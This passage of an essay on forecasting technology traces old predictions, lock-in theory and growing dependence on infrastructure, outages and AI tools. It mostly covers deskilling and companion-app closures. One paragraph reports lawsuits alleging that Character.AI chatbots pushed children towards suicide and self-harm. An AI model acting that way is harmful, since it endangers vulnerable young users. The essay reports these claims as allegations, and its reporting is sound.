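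This arithmetic applies to a prediction judged as a whole. A judge who marks each detail separately should still find that about 70 per cent came true. A prophet who gives many details will therefore look much worse to a reader who asks whether the machine exists as described than to one who counts the correct details.

### A home theatre for 1930

Gilfillan made his own forecast at 23, long before he published his advice. In October 1912, Gilfillan (1912) predicted in *The Future Home Theater* that people would watch and hear plays, concerts and lectures in their sitting rooms, using either of two devices. One would send sound and a moving colour picture down the telephone wires from a central stage and project the picture on the wall. The other would join a phonograph to a film projector and play records borrowed from a public library. He thought both would survive, since wires suited ball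 games and first performances, while records suited trick photography and performances by dead actors. A viewer could also telephone the library and ask it to play a recording down the wire.

He printed an imaginary programme for an evening in 1930, with a baseball game, grand opera, a talk by a presidential candidate, and live views of Los Angeles. Some dramas would last only three seconds, and a history of Greece would run for a year in nightly 15-minute instalments. Serials, very short videos and films on demand are now familiar.

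Gilfillan was right about the function but wrong about the route and the date. He expected most homes to have home theatres within twenty years, by 1932. Most American homes did have a radio by then, but television did not reach half of them until the mid-1950s, and it came by broadcast, a route he had not considered. Both of the routes he had named later carried pictures into the home too, as recorded video and cable. His forecast of the function did not depend on either route.

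His social forecasts were weaker. He expected the moral tone of the home theatre to be "excellent", because families would watch together and a censorship board would have legal power over every production. He thought the state would probably require every house to have one for education, and that nearly all theatres and orchestras would close. He also asked whether representative government could survive once candidates could show their faces and voices to the whole electorate. Representative government survived, though television changed how politicians campaign. One man's record proves little, but it fits Wise's finding that Americans of the period forecast technology better than its effects.

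### The thirteen inventions of 1937

Gilfillan's advice had its largest test in *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), a report for the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body. Ogburn directed the work, and Gilfillan contributed to it. According to Time's *Whither Technology?*, the report was 450,000 words long, and President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise. Inouye and Süsskind (1977), in *"Technological Trends and National Policy," 1937*, called the report the first modern technology assessment.

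Ogburn wanted to forecast social effects more than inventions, and he based his case on the lag between the two. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a syndicated newspaper digest of the report, gives the averages he relied on for 19 very useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. They took 24 years to get from the first working model or patent to the first practical use, another 14 to reach commercial success, and 12 more to reach important use. If an invention needs about fifty years to reach important use, most of those that will matter to the next generation already exist, and a forecaster only has to pick them out.

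It was hard to predict which inventions would succeed. As Godin recounts, Ogburn knew that most inventions fail, and that technical faults, cheaper substitutes, costs, bad management, regulation or public opinion could each keep a sound machine off the market. He hoped that social effects would be easier to foresee, because different inventions often push society in the same direction. Where several powerful inventions pushed the same way, he expected the institution they affected to change.

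The committee urged planners to study thirteen inventions immediately. By about 1980, seven of them were in very wide use: television, plastics, air conditioning, the mechanical cotton picker, the photoelectric cell, synthetic rubber and artificial fibres. Four others were used less widely: prefabricated houses, facsimile transmission, car trailers and aircraft that climb steeply. Petrol from coal and "tray agriculture" (growing crops without soil) remained marginal in the United States. Another judge might classify one or two of these differently, but the committee did fairly well for a list drawn up more than forty years earlier.

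Even some of the successes were right about the function and wrong about the device. The committee expected manufacturers to make the new fibres from plant cellulose, but nylon and polyester, made mostly from oil, took much of the market. The newspaper digest expected the photoelectric cell to read and to perform calculations. Machines now do both, but they use light sensors only for input. The report's harshest critics point to omissions such as nuclear energy, antibiotics, radar, jet engines and the electronic computer. All of these were in use within ten years, and a method that starts from existing inventions is bound to be weak on those still in the laboratory.

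The facsimile newspaper, which a radio receiver would print at home, shows how a forecaster can go wrong by holding on to a device. Ogburn himself had doubts by 1947, ten years after the report. In a passage reproduced in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he noted that a printed paper delivered by post or messenger was a cheap substitute. Farmers, who waited longest for their papers, had the best reason to buy the machine, but many of them had no electricity. Gilfillan, against his own advice, kept forecasting the machine. In 1964 he still listed the home radio-printed newspaper beside television and the helicopter as a fundamental invention that lacked support, although radio and television were by then bringing the news into nearly every American home.

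The boldest part of the 1937 work concerned the cotton picker. Ogburn asked whether surplus labour from the South would flood the cities of the North and West, warned that the effect on Black Americans might be catastrophic, and thought southern politics might change greatly. Manufacturers began selling pickers in quantity after the war, and by the end of the 1960s machines picked nearly all American cotton. Between 1940 and 1970 more than four million Black southerners moved away, and southern politics changed profoundly. But Ogburn phrased much of this as a question, which cannot be proved wrong. Migration also surged with wartime factory jobs, before many farms had the machine, so economic historians still argue about how much the picker drove people out and how much higher wages drew them away. The forecast that air conditioning "may or may not" affect southern cities was even harder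 to disprove.

### Why a detailed story sounds likelier

Forecasters often name a device even though doing so makes a forecast less likely to come true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed why in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). People sometimes judge it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is true, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. This is impossible, because each of the two things is true in every case where both are.

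In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. They then asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

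In an experiment closer to prophecy, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.47 per cent. Both averages are geometric means, which a few very high guesses distort less than an ordinary average. The analysts gave the more detailed forecast more than three times the probability of the plainer one. In a similar experiment, students put the chance of a flood that would drown more than a thousand Americans at 2.2 per cent, and the chance of a California earthquake causing such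 a flood at 3.1 per cent.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a story with a believable cause feels more probable than its ending alone, and that this explains some of the appeal of scenarios. By the same reasoning, a reader in 1909 would probably have found Vashti's glowing plate more believable than a bare statement that people on opposite sides of the Earth would one day see each other as they talked. The writer is open to the same illusion. A storyteller also has little choice but to describe a specific device, because the characters need something to use.

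Critics have argued that the wording explains a good deal of the fallacy. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer suggested in 1999 that people often take "probable" to mean "plausible" or "well supported", in which case the students' answer about Linda makes sense. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that the form of the question matters. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of people gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 per cent did.

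Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published them in 2001. When they asked about numbers of people, the effect sometimes persisted and sometimes vanished, and the two men still disagreed about why. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated part of this work with 1,032 people in 2021. They found the effect again for Linda, even with clearer wording, but not for a second character named James. The effect seems to be real but to depend on the story.

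The experiment in Istanbul escapes some of the criticism because the analysts gave numerical probabilities for dated events and did not have to interpret a character sketch. Its weakness is that each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a route to a crisis that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group was too sceptical about the plain event because it forgot how many ways the event could happen. People who dismiss a function because they cannot picture the machine make the same mistake.

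### Red balls and blue balls

A forecaster who knows all the rival devices still can't name the winner, and arithmetic and psychology do not explain why. The economist W. Brian Arthur offered an explanation in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), based on increasing returns, where a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Each extra petrol car, for example, makes it more worthwhile to open filling stations and train mechanics, which make a petrol car a better choice for the next buyer.

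Arthur's model has two technologies and two kinds of buyer, each of which naturally prefers a different technology. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and the early ones buy what they prefer. Eventually, by chance, so many more buyers of one kind have arrived that their technology's popularity outweighs the other buyers' preference, and everyone chooses it from then on. Economists call this lock-in, meaning that one rival has won and is costly to leave.

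The role of luck is easier to see with an urn, and Arthur also worked on urns with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each draw takes out a ball at random, then returns it with another of the same colour, like a person copying a random earlier adopter. After two draws, the chance of two new red balls is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance of two new blue balls is also one third, as is the chance of one of each. After any number of draws, every possible number of new red balls is equally likely. Red's share eventually settles down, with equal chances of ending up anywhere between nothing and 100 per cent.

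Now suppose popularity matters more, as it does with telephones or software. Let *x* be red's share of the balls so far, and let the next adopter pick red with probability *x*²/(*x*² + (1 − *x*)²). Squaring the shares makes the leading color more likely to be picked than its share alone would.

| Red's share so far | Chance of red if people copy at random | Chance of red if shares are squared |
|---|---|---|
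| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

The urn starts with one ball of each colour, so either colour is equally likely to be added first. If it is red, red then has two of the three balls and an 80 per cent chance of gaining the next one, which rises to 90 and then 94 per cent if red keeps gaining. In about 54 per cent of runs, the first colour added also gains every later ball. In the rest, the lead may change for a while, but one colour always ends up with nearly all the balls, and it is equally likely to be either.

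Before the first draw, a forecaster who understood this urn could say with complete confidence that one colour would take over. She could also say how many people would have adopted something after a thousand draws, but she could do no better than a coin toss at predicting which colour would take over. This is Bell's distinction between structures and events, in a form anyone can test at home.

Quality changes the odds but doesn't remove luck. If red is twice as attractive as blue when they are equally popular, it has a two in three chance of winning the first adopter. But if blue wins that adopter, the next one is twice as likely to choose blue as red, because that single sale more than offsets red's higher quality.

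Real markets differ from the model of coloured balls in several ways. Companies look ahead, and may give their products away at first to build a lead. Governments set standards, which can settle a contest at once. New technologies also arrive, as streaming did when it displaced the compact disc, so lock-in need not last. Patents can interfere too. Gilfillan recalls that James Watt wanted to use a crank to turn a wheel with his steam engine, but found that someone had patented that use of it. He devised a set of gears instead, and dropped them when the patent expired. A forecaster in the 1770s could have foreseen rotating engines, but could hardly have foreseen that Watt would use gears for a decade.

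### The typewriter keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history the economic historian Paul David told in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners arranged the letters while developing an early typewriter, whose type bars tended to clash and jam, and Remington began to manufacture it in 1873. Better mechanisms soon made jams less of a problem, but by the 1890s typing schools were teaching touch typing on QWERTY. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, and typists learned on the machines that employers had. In 1936 August Dvorak and William Dealey patented a rival layout. According to David, US Navy tests suggested that the gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work, yet hardly anybody switched.

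The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious faults in the Navy's tests and pointed out that Dvorak himself had been the Navy's leading expert on time and motion. They preferred a 1956 government experiment by Earle Strong, in which typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. When a group of QWERTY typists then had similar extra training, they improved more. Dvorak's supporters accuse Strong of bias, but later studies have usually put the advantage of Dvorak's layout at only a few per cent. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that QWERTY had beaten many other keyboards on merit, and that when a better product is worth the cost of switching, somebody can make money by helping people switch.

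The dispute is mainly about whether the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, and Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger evidence on that question. That question matters less to a forecaster. If several layouts are about equally good, quality gives no clue to which will win, so someone in 1873 could have foreseen that clerks would write on machines but could not have foreseen the order of the letters.

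Liebowitz and Margolis's broader claim, that markets generally pick the better product, is a stronger challenge to the idea that devices are unforeseeable. If they are right, someone who can measure quality can often name the winner. The economist Neil Kay went further in *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins* (2013), arguing that QWERTY suited the early machine so well that it would probably win again. Even so, a forecaster would have needed to know a good deal about type bars to predict this.

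### When the device can be foreseen

Sometimes only a few devices could perform a function, and then forecasting the function is nearly the same as forecasting the device. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and television from stations in orbit. A satellite stays above the same spot on the equator only if it circles at a height of about 36,000 kilometres, so physics determined the orbit he proposed, and communications satellites have used it since the 1960s. Clarke also expected the stations to have crews, which physics did not require, and he was wrong about that.

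Experts have also done well with machines already in development. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) discusses the historian Jill Lepore's review of *Toward the Year 2018*, a book of forecasts from 1968. Lepore concluded that inventors had since produced most of the expected machines, but that most of those machines had had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". Her conclusion counts against the idea that social foresight is easy. It is also weaker evidence of foresight about devices than it seems. Her example from J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs concerns sending pictures and texts and operating computers at a distance, which are functions that many different machines now perform.

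Steady trends in cost, which Albright credited for the success of forecasts about computing, are the best guide to a device. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the cheapest type of chip had doubled about once a year. He projected the trend ten years ahead, to 65,000 components in 1975, and chips of that year came close. He also correctly predicted what such chips would make possible, including home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communication equipment, and he could use the trend to estimate when each would become affordable.

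Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox, used the same kind of reasoning in 1972 to describe the "Dynabook", a flat computer for children about the size of a notebook. It would weigh less than four pounds and, he hoped, cost no more than $500. Apple's first iPad, in 2010, weighed about a pound and a half and cost $499. Kay was specific about the device nearly forty years ahead, but engineers who knew his design went on to build portable computers, so like Bush he helped to cause what he forecast. Chip companies did the same on a larger scale when they planned their factories around Moore's line.

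A trend is likely to continue only if the reason for it still holds. Between the mid-1930s and the late 1950s the cruising speed of airliners rose from about 200 miles an hour to nearly 600, and many people in the 1960s expected supersonic travel to become normal. But only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and today's airliners cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707 of 1958. Each smaller transistor had been cheaper to make, but flying faster than sound burned far more fuel per passenger and made a boom that people on the ground would not accept.

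## Why does dependence grow whichever device wins, and how far has it gone?

Nokia made roughly four in ten mobile phones sold in 2008. By 2014 it had sold its phone business to Microsoft, which soon gave up on it too. Hardly any of Nokia's customers stopped carrying a phone. They bought an iPhone or a Samsung, kept their numbers and needed a phone as much as before.

People come to depend on a function like this in four steps. They adopt a new service because it is convenient. The old service loses customers and closes or shrinks. People then lose the skills that the old service required. Finally, other organisations redesign their work assuming that everybody has the new service.

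Parking is a small example. A town lets drivers pay by phone, and most of them do. The council removes the coin machines, because emptying them costs more than they take in. Drivers stop carrying coins. Then the council sends out wardens who check number plates against the payment company's database, and a driver whose phone is dead can no longer park legally. This would happen with any app the town chose. While the coin machines were still there, a driver who disliked the app could go back to coins. To bring coins back now, the town would need new machines, a new way of checking cars and drivers who carry change.

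### The last customers to leave

The old service often closes even though many people still want it, because each person who leaves raises the price for those who stay. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to run, however many people use it. With 100,000 users, each pays $10. If 90 per cent of them move to a new service, the remaining 10,000 must pay $100 each, and some will leave because of the price. If half leave, the other 5,000 must pay $200 each, though nobody has decided to abolish the service.

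The old service can close suddenly. Suppose the most that each of the 100,000 people would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $50. The operator can cover its costs by charging about $14, which about 72,000 people will pay. As the new service improves, the old one becomes worth less to everybody. When the top of the range has fallen to $40, the only price that still covers the costs is $20, which 50,000 people will pay. When the top falls to $39, no price covers the costs and the service closes, even though it had about 50,000 customers shortly before and some 74,000 people would still pay the original $10.

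Real operators can usually cut their costs as customers leave. For example, a bus company drops its evening service, or a bank closes its smaller branches. This keeps the service running for longer but makes it worse, so people leave for that reason instead.

Danish letters followed this path closely. Danes sent about 1.4 billion letters in 2000 and about 110 million in 2024, after the state had moved most official post online. An ordinary stamp came to cost 29 kroner, more than four dollars. PostNord, the state-owned postal company, delivered its last Danish letter on 30 December 2025 and removed its red postboxes. A private company still delivers letters, so the alternative has shrunk but not disappeared.

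Sometimes the old service was also a fallback. A traditional British landline took its power from the telephone exchange, so it kept working in a power cut at home. Its replacement carries calls over broadband through a router that needs mains electricity. Customers who switched for faster internet probably didn't think of it as giving up an emergency phone. Phone companies plan to finish the change by the end of January 2027, and they must offer a backup to customers who would otherwise be unable to call an ambulance in a power cut.

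### Bainbridge's ironies

The best explanation of the third step is still "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote about pilots and the operators of chemical plants and power stations.

She argued that designers automate a job because they think people are slow and unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers cannot work out how to automate. In practice, people are left to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes them worse at both.

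Even a keen observer cannot pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. The machine may also hide the early signs of trouble. If a valve is slowly sticking, an automatic controller compensates, and the operator sees normal readings until the controller can no longer compensate.

Taking over from a machine is hard. Physical skill fades without practice, so an operator who once made small, well-timed adjustments now overshoots and has to correct himself. Knowledge fades too, since people recall facts more easily when they use them often. An operator who has been watching a screen must also find out what state the plant is in, which he would already know if he had been controlling it by hand. And he takes over only when something unusual has happened, so he needs more skill than the ordinary job used to demand.

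Bainbridge noticed that the first generation of operators hides the problem, because they still rely on skills they learned doing the work by hand, which their replacements will never have had the chance to learn. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen.

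Airlines have since provided some evidence. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. A pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift, and all 228 people on board died. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested the idea more systematically by taking away the automatic systems while 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They did worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was, planning what to do next and recognising a faulty instrument, so knowledge seems to have faded more than physical skill.

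However, flying became much safer over the decades in which airlines automated it. A system as a whole can fail less often even as the people who back it up lose skill and become less prepared for the rare failures. Their loss is milder than that of Forster's passenger, whose arm is too weak to lift a book.

### Pipes, worms and clocks

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the information scientist Karen Ruhleder explained why people rarely notice the fourth step. In "Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure" (1996), they argued that whether something is infrastructure depends on who is using it and for what. A cook uses the water supply to make dinner without thinking about it, but a city planner has to think about it. Star and Ruhleder also noted that infrastructure sits inside other arrangements, grows out of older systems, and becomes visible when it breaks, and that people learn to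 take it for granted as they join a group.

If they are right, asking people how much they depend on something is a poor way to find out. A shopkeeper who says he could manage without the internet may not know that his till, his alarm and his supplier's lorries all use it.

For example, most people think of the Global Positioning System (GPS) as a way to find a street, but phone companies, broadcasters and banks also began to set their clocks by the very accurate time its satellites broadcast. In January 2016, while the US Air Force was retiring an old satellite, some of the others began to send a time that was wrong by about 13 millionths of a second. Drivers would not have noticed, but telecoms companies received hours of alarms, and digital radio broadcasts in Britain broke up. A 2019 study for the American standards agency estimated that losing GPS altogether would cost the United States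 about $1 billion a day.

Star and Ruhleder's own case also shows that the four steps don't always follow one another, because the system they studied never got beyond the first. It was the Worm Community System, software that let biologists who worked on a tiny worm share data and papers. Its developers consulted the biologists carefully, and most of those who tried it liked it, but few used it regularly. It needed a type of computer that many laboratories didn't own and skills that their staff didn't have, and the biologists turned to simpler tools, including the early Web.

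### What an outage reveals

If infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks, outages are the best evidence of how far dependence has gone. The three tests of dependence are wide use, great harm from loss, and a lack of alternatives. Nobody doubts that use is wide, so outages matter as evidence for the other two.

The most expensive recent example began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to the Windows computers it protects. The update made the software try to read 21 values when the program had supplied only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start could not receive the fix, so technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete a file from each.

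Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, fewer than one in a hundred of those running Windows. That was enough to stop flights, postpone hospital appointments and take television channels off the air, because the buyers of this kind of protection tend to be large organisations that many people rely on. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million.

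The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. These companies take in almost $19 trillion a year, so the loss equaled about two and a half hours of their revenue. It fell very unevenly but was far from ruinous. Some alternatives were also still available, such as the handwritten boarding passes that staff at one Indian airline issued.

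A cluster of failures in November 2026 had no common supplier. According to *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026), Americans sent 6.4 million complaints to Downdetector, a website that collects reports of failing services, in the seven days to 17 November, four times the usual number.

Microsoft's failure was the largest. It disrupted email and other office services in 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*) and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes (EconoTimes, 2026, *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking*). A hidden defect made the servers that connect users to their mailboxes stop responding under heavy load. According to Microsoft's incident report (2026), three ordinary conditions had coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the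 same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. Without the defect, the system would have coped.

On the afternoon of 13 November, a few hours after Microsoft's service recovered, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all takeoffs in the United States for more than four hours. The agency counted 12,462 cancellations that day, according to EconoTimes. The agency's first findings pointed to two sites on its communications network, including one in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. The other cases were smaller. A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. The next day a faulty internal update interrupted Apple's App Store and other services, and a classified network at the National Security Agency went down during scheduled maintenance.

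Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government and the companies found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. AI may still be indirectly connected, because AI tools have been finding security flaws quickly and organisations are hurrying to patch them, which can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed patching for the failure at the National Security Agency, and Senator Mark Warner thought the same might be true more widely. Mark Giles of Ookla, which owns Downdetector, thought the timing was mostly coincidence. He told Gioino that, excluding the pandemic years, large outages in the company's American and British figures have become rarer since about 2022. His figures show how many people complained, but not why a service failed or how much harm it did.

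In four of the five cases, someone had been maintaining or improving the system. Microsoft's defect came from a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and CrowdStrike's failure in 2024 also began with an update. Forster imagined a Machine that decays because nobody can repair the equipment that does the repairs. Today's networks more often fail because people are constantly working on them, so someone who understands the latest change is usually available.

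### Doctors and pupils without the machine

Outages test whether an alternative exists, but they give little evidence of whether people could still use it well. Several recent studies of AI assistance have measured this directly.

The most widely reported study, published by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, comes from four medical centres in Poland. Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, began to use AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI, and compared the three months before its arrival with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards.

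A fall of six percentage points in three months would be alarming if the AI had caused it, but something else may have changed. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the AI during those months. The clinics were also busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period against 795 in the first. The doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of the patients they examined with the AI, fewer than before it arrived. Loss of skill cannot easily explain why they did worse with the AI than they had without it, but tiredness or a different mix of patients could. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence on how quickly doctors lose their skill.

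Experiments on learners are more convincing, because the researchers decided at random who got help. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than students without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away for an exam, those students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. A second version, which gave teacher-prepared hints instead of the answer, raised practice scores far more and did no measurable harm in the exam.

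Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, an AI company, found something similar among adults in 2026. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and those without one scored 67 per cent. The assistant did not make programmers significantly faster. Those who asked it to explain things learned more than those who only asked for code.

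These people had never acquired the skill. Bainbridge expected this problem with the second generation of operators, and it is harder to see than forgetting, because nobody's performance gets worse. But both experiments were short, and both found that the effect depended on how people used the tool. They do not show that a profession has already lost the ability to work without AI, and in 2026 most professions still have plenty of people who trained without it.

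### When a companion's maker goes bankrupt

Emotional reliance is harder to measure than a hospital's reliance on Windows, but it faced something like a test in October 2026, when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The service, on which people talk to AI characters, had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. The Character.AI Team (2026), in *An Update on Character.ai*, told users that the service was still running but that the company would wind it down if no suitable buyer appeared. Users could download their data and follow a link to sources of support.

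Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won an auction for Character.ai that ended in early December, bidding more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), existing users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and a second bidder is ready if the deal falls through. A judge still has to approve the sale, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. Attorneys general from 42 states have objected to the transfer of users' conversations.

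So far the adults have lost nothing, so the case shows more about the risk than about the harm. The company's finances are a hint that the average user did not rely on it heavily. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts its losses at $8 million to $9 million a month, which is less than 50 cents for each of its 20 million monthly users in 2025. The company also had lawsuits to fight and may have been bad at charging, but if most users could not bear to lose the service, it should have been able to collect 50 cents a month from them.

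Younger users have lost more. Private lawsuits allege that the company's chatbots pushed children towards suicide and self-harm, and the company stopped people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Some of them described the ban as "absolute hell". More than two million of the service's 21 million American accounts belong to minors, and the buyer will not receive those accounts. The ban may well have protected these users, but if dependence is judged by how much it hurts to lose something, people can depend heavily on a thing that harms them.

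Other companion services have closed or changed, and some of their users grieved. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users held digital funerals when an app called Soulmate closed in 2023. When the makers of Replika, another companion app, removed its erotic role-play earlier that year, users called their companions "lobotomized". The researchers collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums about relationships with AI. In a random sample of 500, one in ten discussed an ending of some kind. Some of these posts came from people who had deleted the app themselves, and they seemed to find it easier to move on. People who thought of the companion as a person tended to grieve most.

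In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, with GPT-5 for most ChatGPT users. The protests that followed were about work as well as companionship, and OpenAI restored the model within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to bring it back. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, and about 13 per cent described building their work around it. One creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business".

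The campaign was small, however. Those posts came from 381 accounts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it reported that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, some of them very unhappy.

There are many alternatives to any one AI companion, and some users try to rebuild a lost character on another service. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, found that some members had moved their companions from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while others doubted that this was possible. A physical device can be harder to save. *AI Gossip* (2025) recounts that Moxie, a companion robot that needed a constant connection to its maker's computers, became useless when the company ran out of money. Companies don't have to plan for a closure, and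 *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that few people expect them to help users through one.

By the three tests, companion services resemble the pacemaker more than they resemble the electricity supply. Losing one may be terrible for a person who relies on it, but the rest of society would hardly notice. This could change if many more people relied on them and let their other friendships lapse, but no one has yet shown that this is happening on a large scale.

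### Things that people managed without

Wide use does not always lead to dependence. Minitel, a terminal that the French telephone company gave to households for free from the early 1980s, once had about 25 million users. They looked up phone numbers, booked trains, checked their bank accounts and sent each other flirtatious messages. The company switched the system off in June 2012, after users had been drifting to the Web for more than a decade, and the closure caused more nostalgia than hardship. A forecaster in 1990 would have been wrong to say that the French could not do without Minitel, but close to right to say that they could not do without booking trains from home.

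In 1987 governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used to cool refrigerators and drive aerosol sprays, because they were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers had substitutes ready or soon developed them, and the gases disappeared from new products. Most refrigerator owners never knew about the change. The industry had seemed to depend on these gases, but it needed only some gas with suitable properties.

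People less often give up a function altogether. Airline passengers did so in 2003, when the last Concordes retired and scheduled supersonic travel ended. They went back to crossing the Atlantic in seven or eight hours. None of the last three steps to dependence had taken place: Concorde had never carried enough people to push out slower aircraft, no airport had been redesigned around three-hour crossings, and the slower service was better than ever.

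### Why the Machine has not stopped

The nearest thing today to Forster's Machine is the electricity supply, which failed across almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Trains stopped between stations, card payments failed and many mobile phones lost their signal. People bought battery radios and candles with whatever cash they had. Officials linked several deaths to the blackout, including some from generator fumes. Because of this harm, a forecast of dependence on electricity passes the second test. But although the blackout was one of the largest in European history, almost everybody had power again by the next morning.

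One reason is that people still know how to repair these systems. After the American flight stoppage in November 2026, engineers tested the routers in Texas and Arkansas. The FAA and its contractor had help from the FBI and from two rival makers of network equipment, Juniper and Cisco (Kite, *FAA ground stop*, 2026). The FAA also paused further installations of the new router (Scripps News, *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage*, 2026).

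People also complain about faults at once, whereas Vashti gets used to each one before the next comes. Microsoft's customers, for example, sent Downdetector 7.8 million reports in about a day.

Another reason is that the systems have different owners. Someone who could not open Outlook on 12 November could still telephone, text or use Gmail. Even within one system, a failure is often partial because the designers or operators chose to limit it. The Federal Aviation Administration kept aircraft on the ground "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Passengers spent the night in airports because the agency chose to delay flights rather than accept a possible risk in the air.

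Having several suppliers can protect customers less than they expect. If one network fails 1 per cent of the time, its customers lose about 88 hours of service a year. If they add an equally reliable, completely separate network, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. But if both networks rent space on the same cable, and the cable fails half a per cent of the time, customers will lose about 44 hours a year however many suppliers on that cable they use.

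On 8 July 2022, a mistake during an upgrade brought down the network of Rogers, a Canadian telephone and internet company with more than 12 million customers. Some of them could not reach the emergency services. Debit-card payments also failed for customers of other phone companies, because Interac, which runs the national debit system, relied on Rogers. Many Rogers engineers could not call each other because their own phones used the failed network. The outage lasted about a day for most people. Afterwards, Interac added a second network supplier, and the big phone companies agreed to carry each other's emergency calls in a similar crisis.

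Governments have also begun to keep old services open. Sweden, where few people still pay with cash, advises households to keep some at home in case of a crisis. Norway strengthened its law in October 2024 so that most shops with staff must accept cash. In the example of the service with 10,000 customers left, this is like having the other 90,000 pay most of the $1 million for something they hardly ever use. That may be good value as insurance, but only if the rest of the old system also survives, including banks that will take a shop's deposits.

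## How have AI forecasts done on systems and on social effects?

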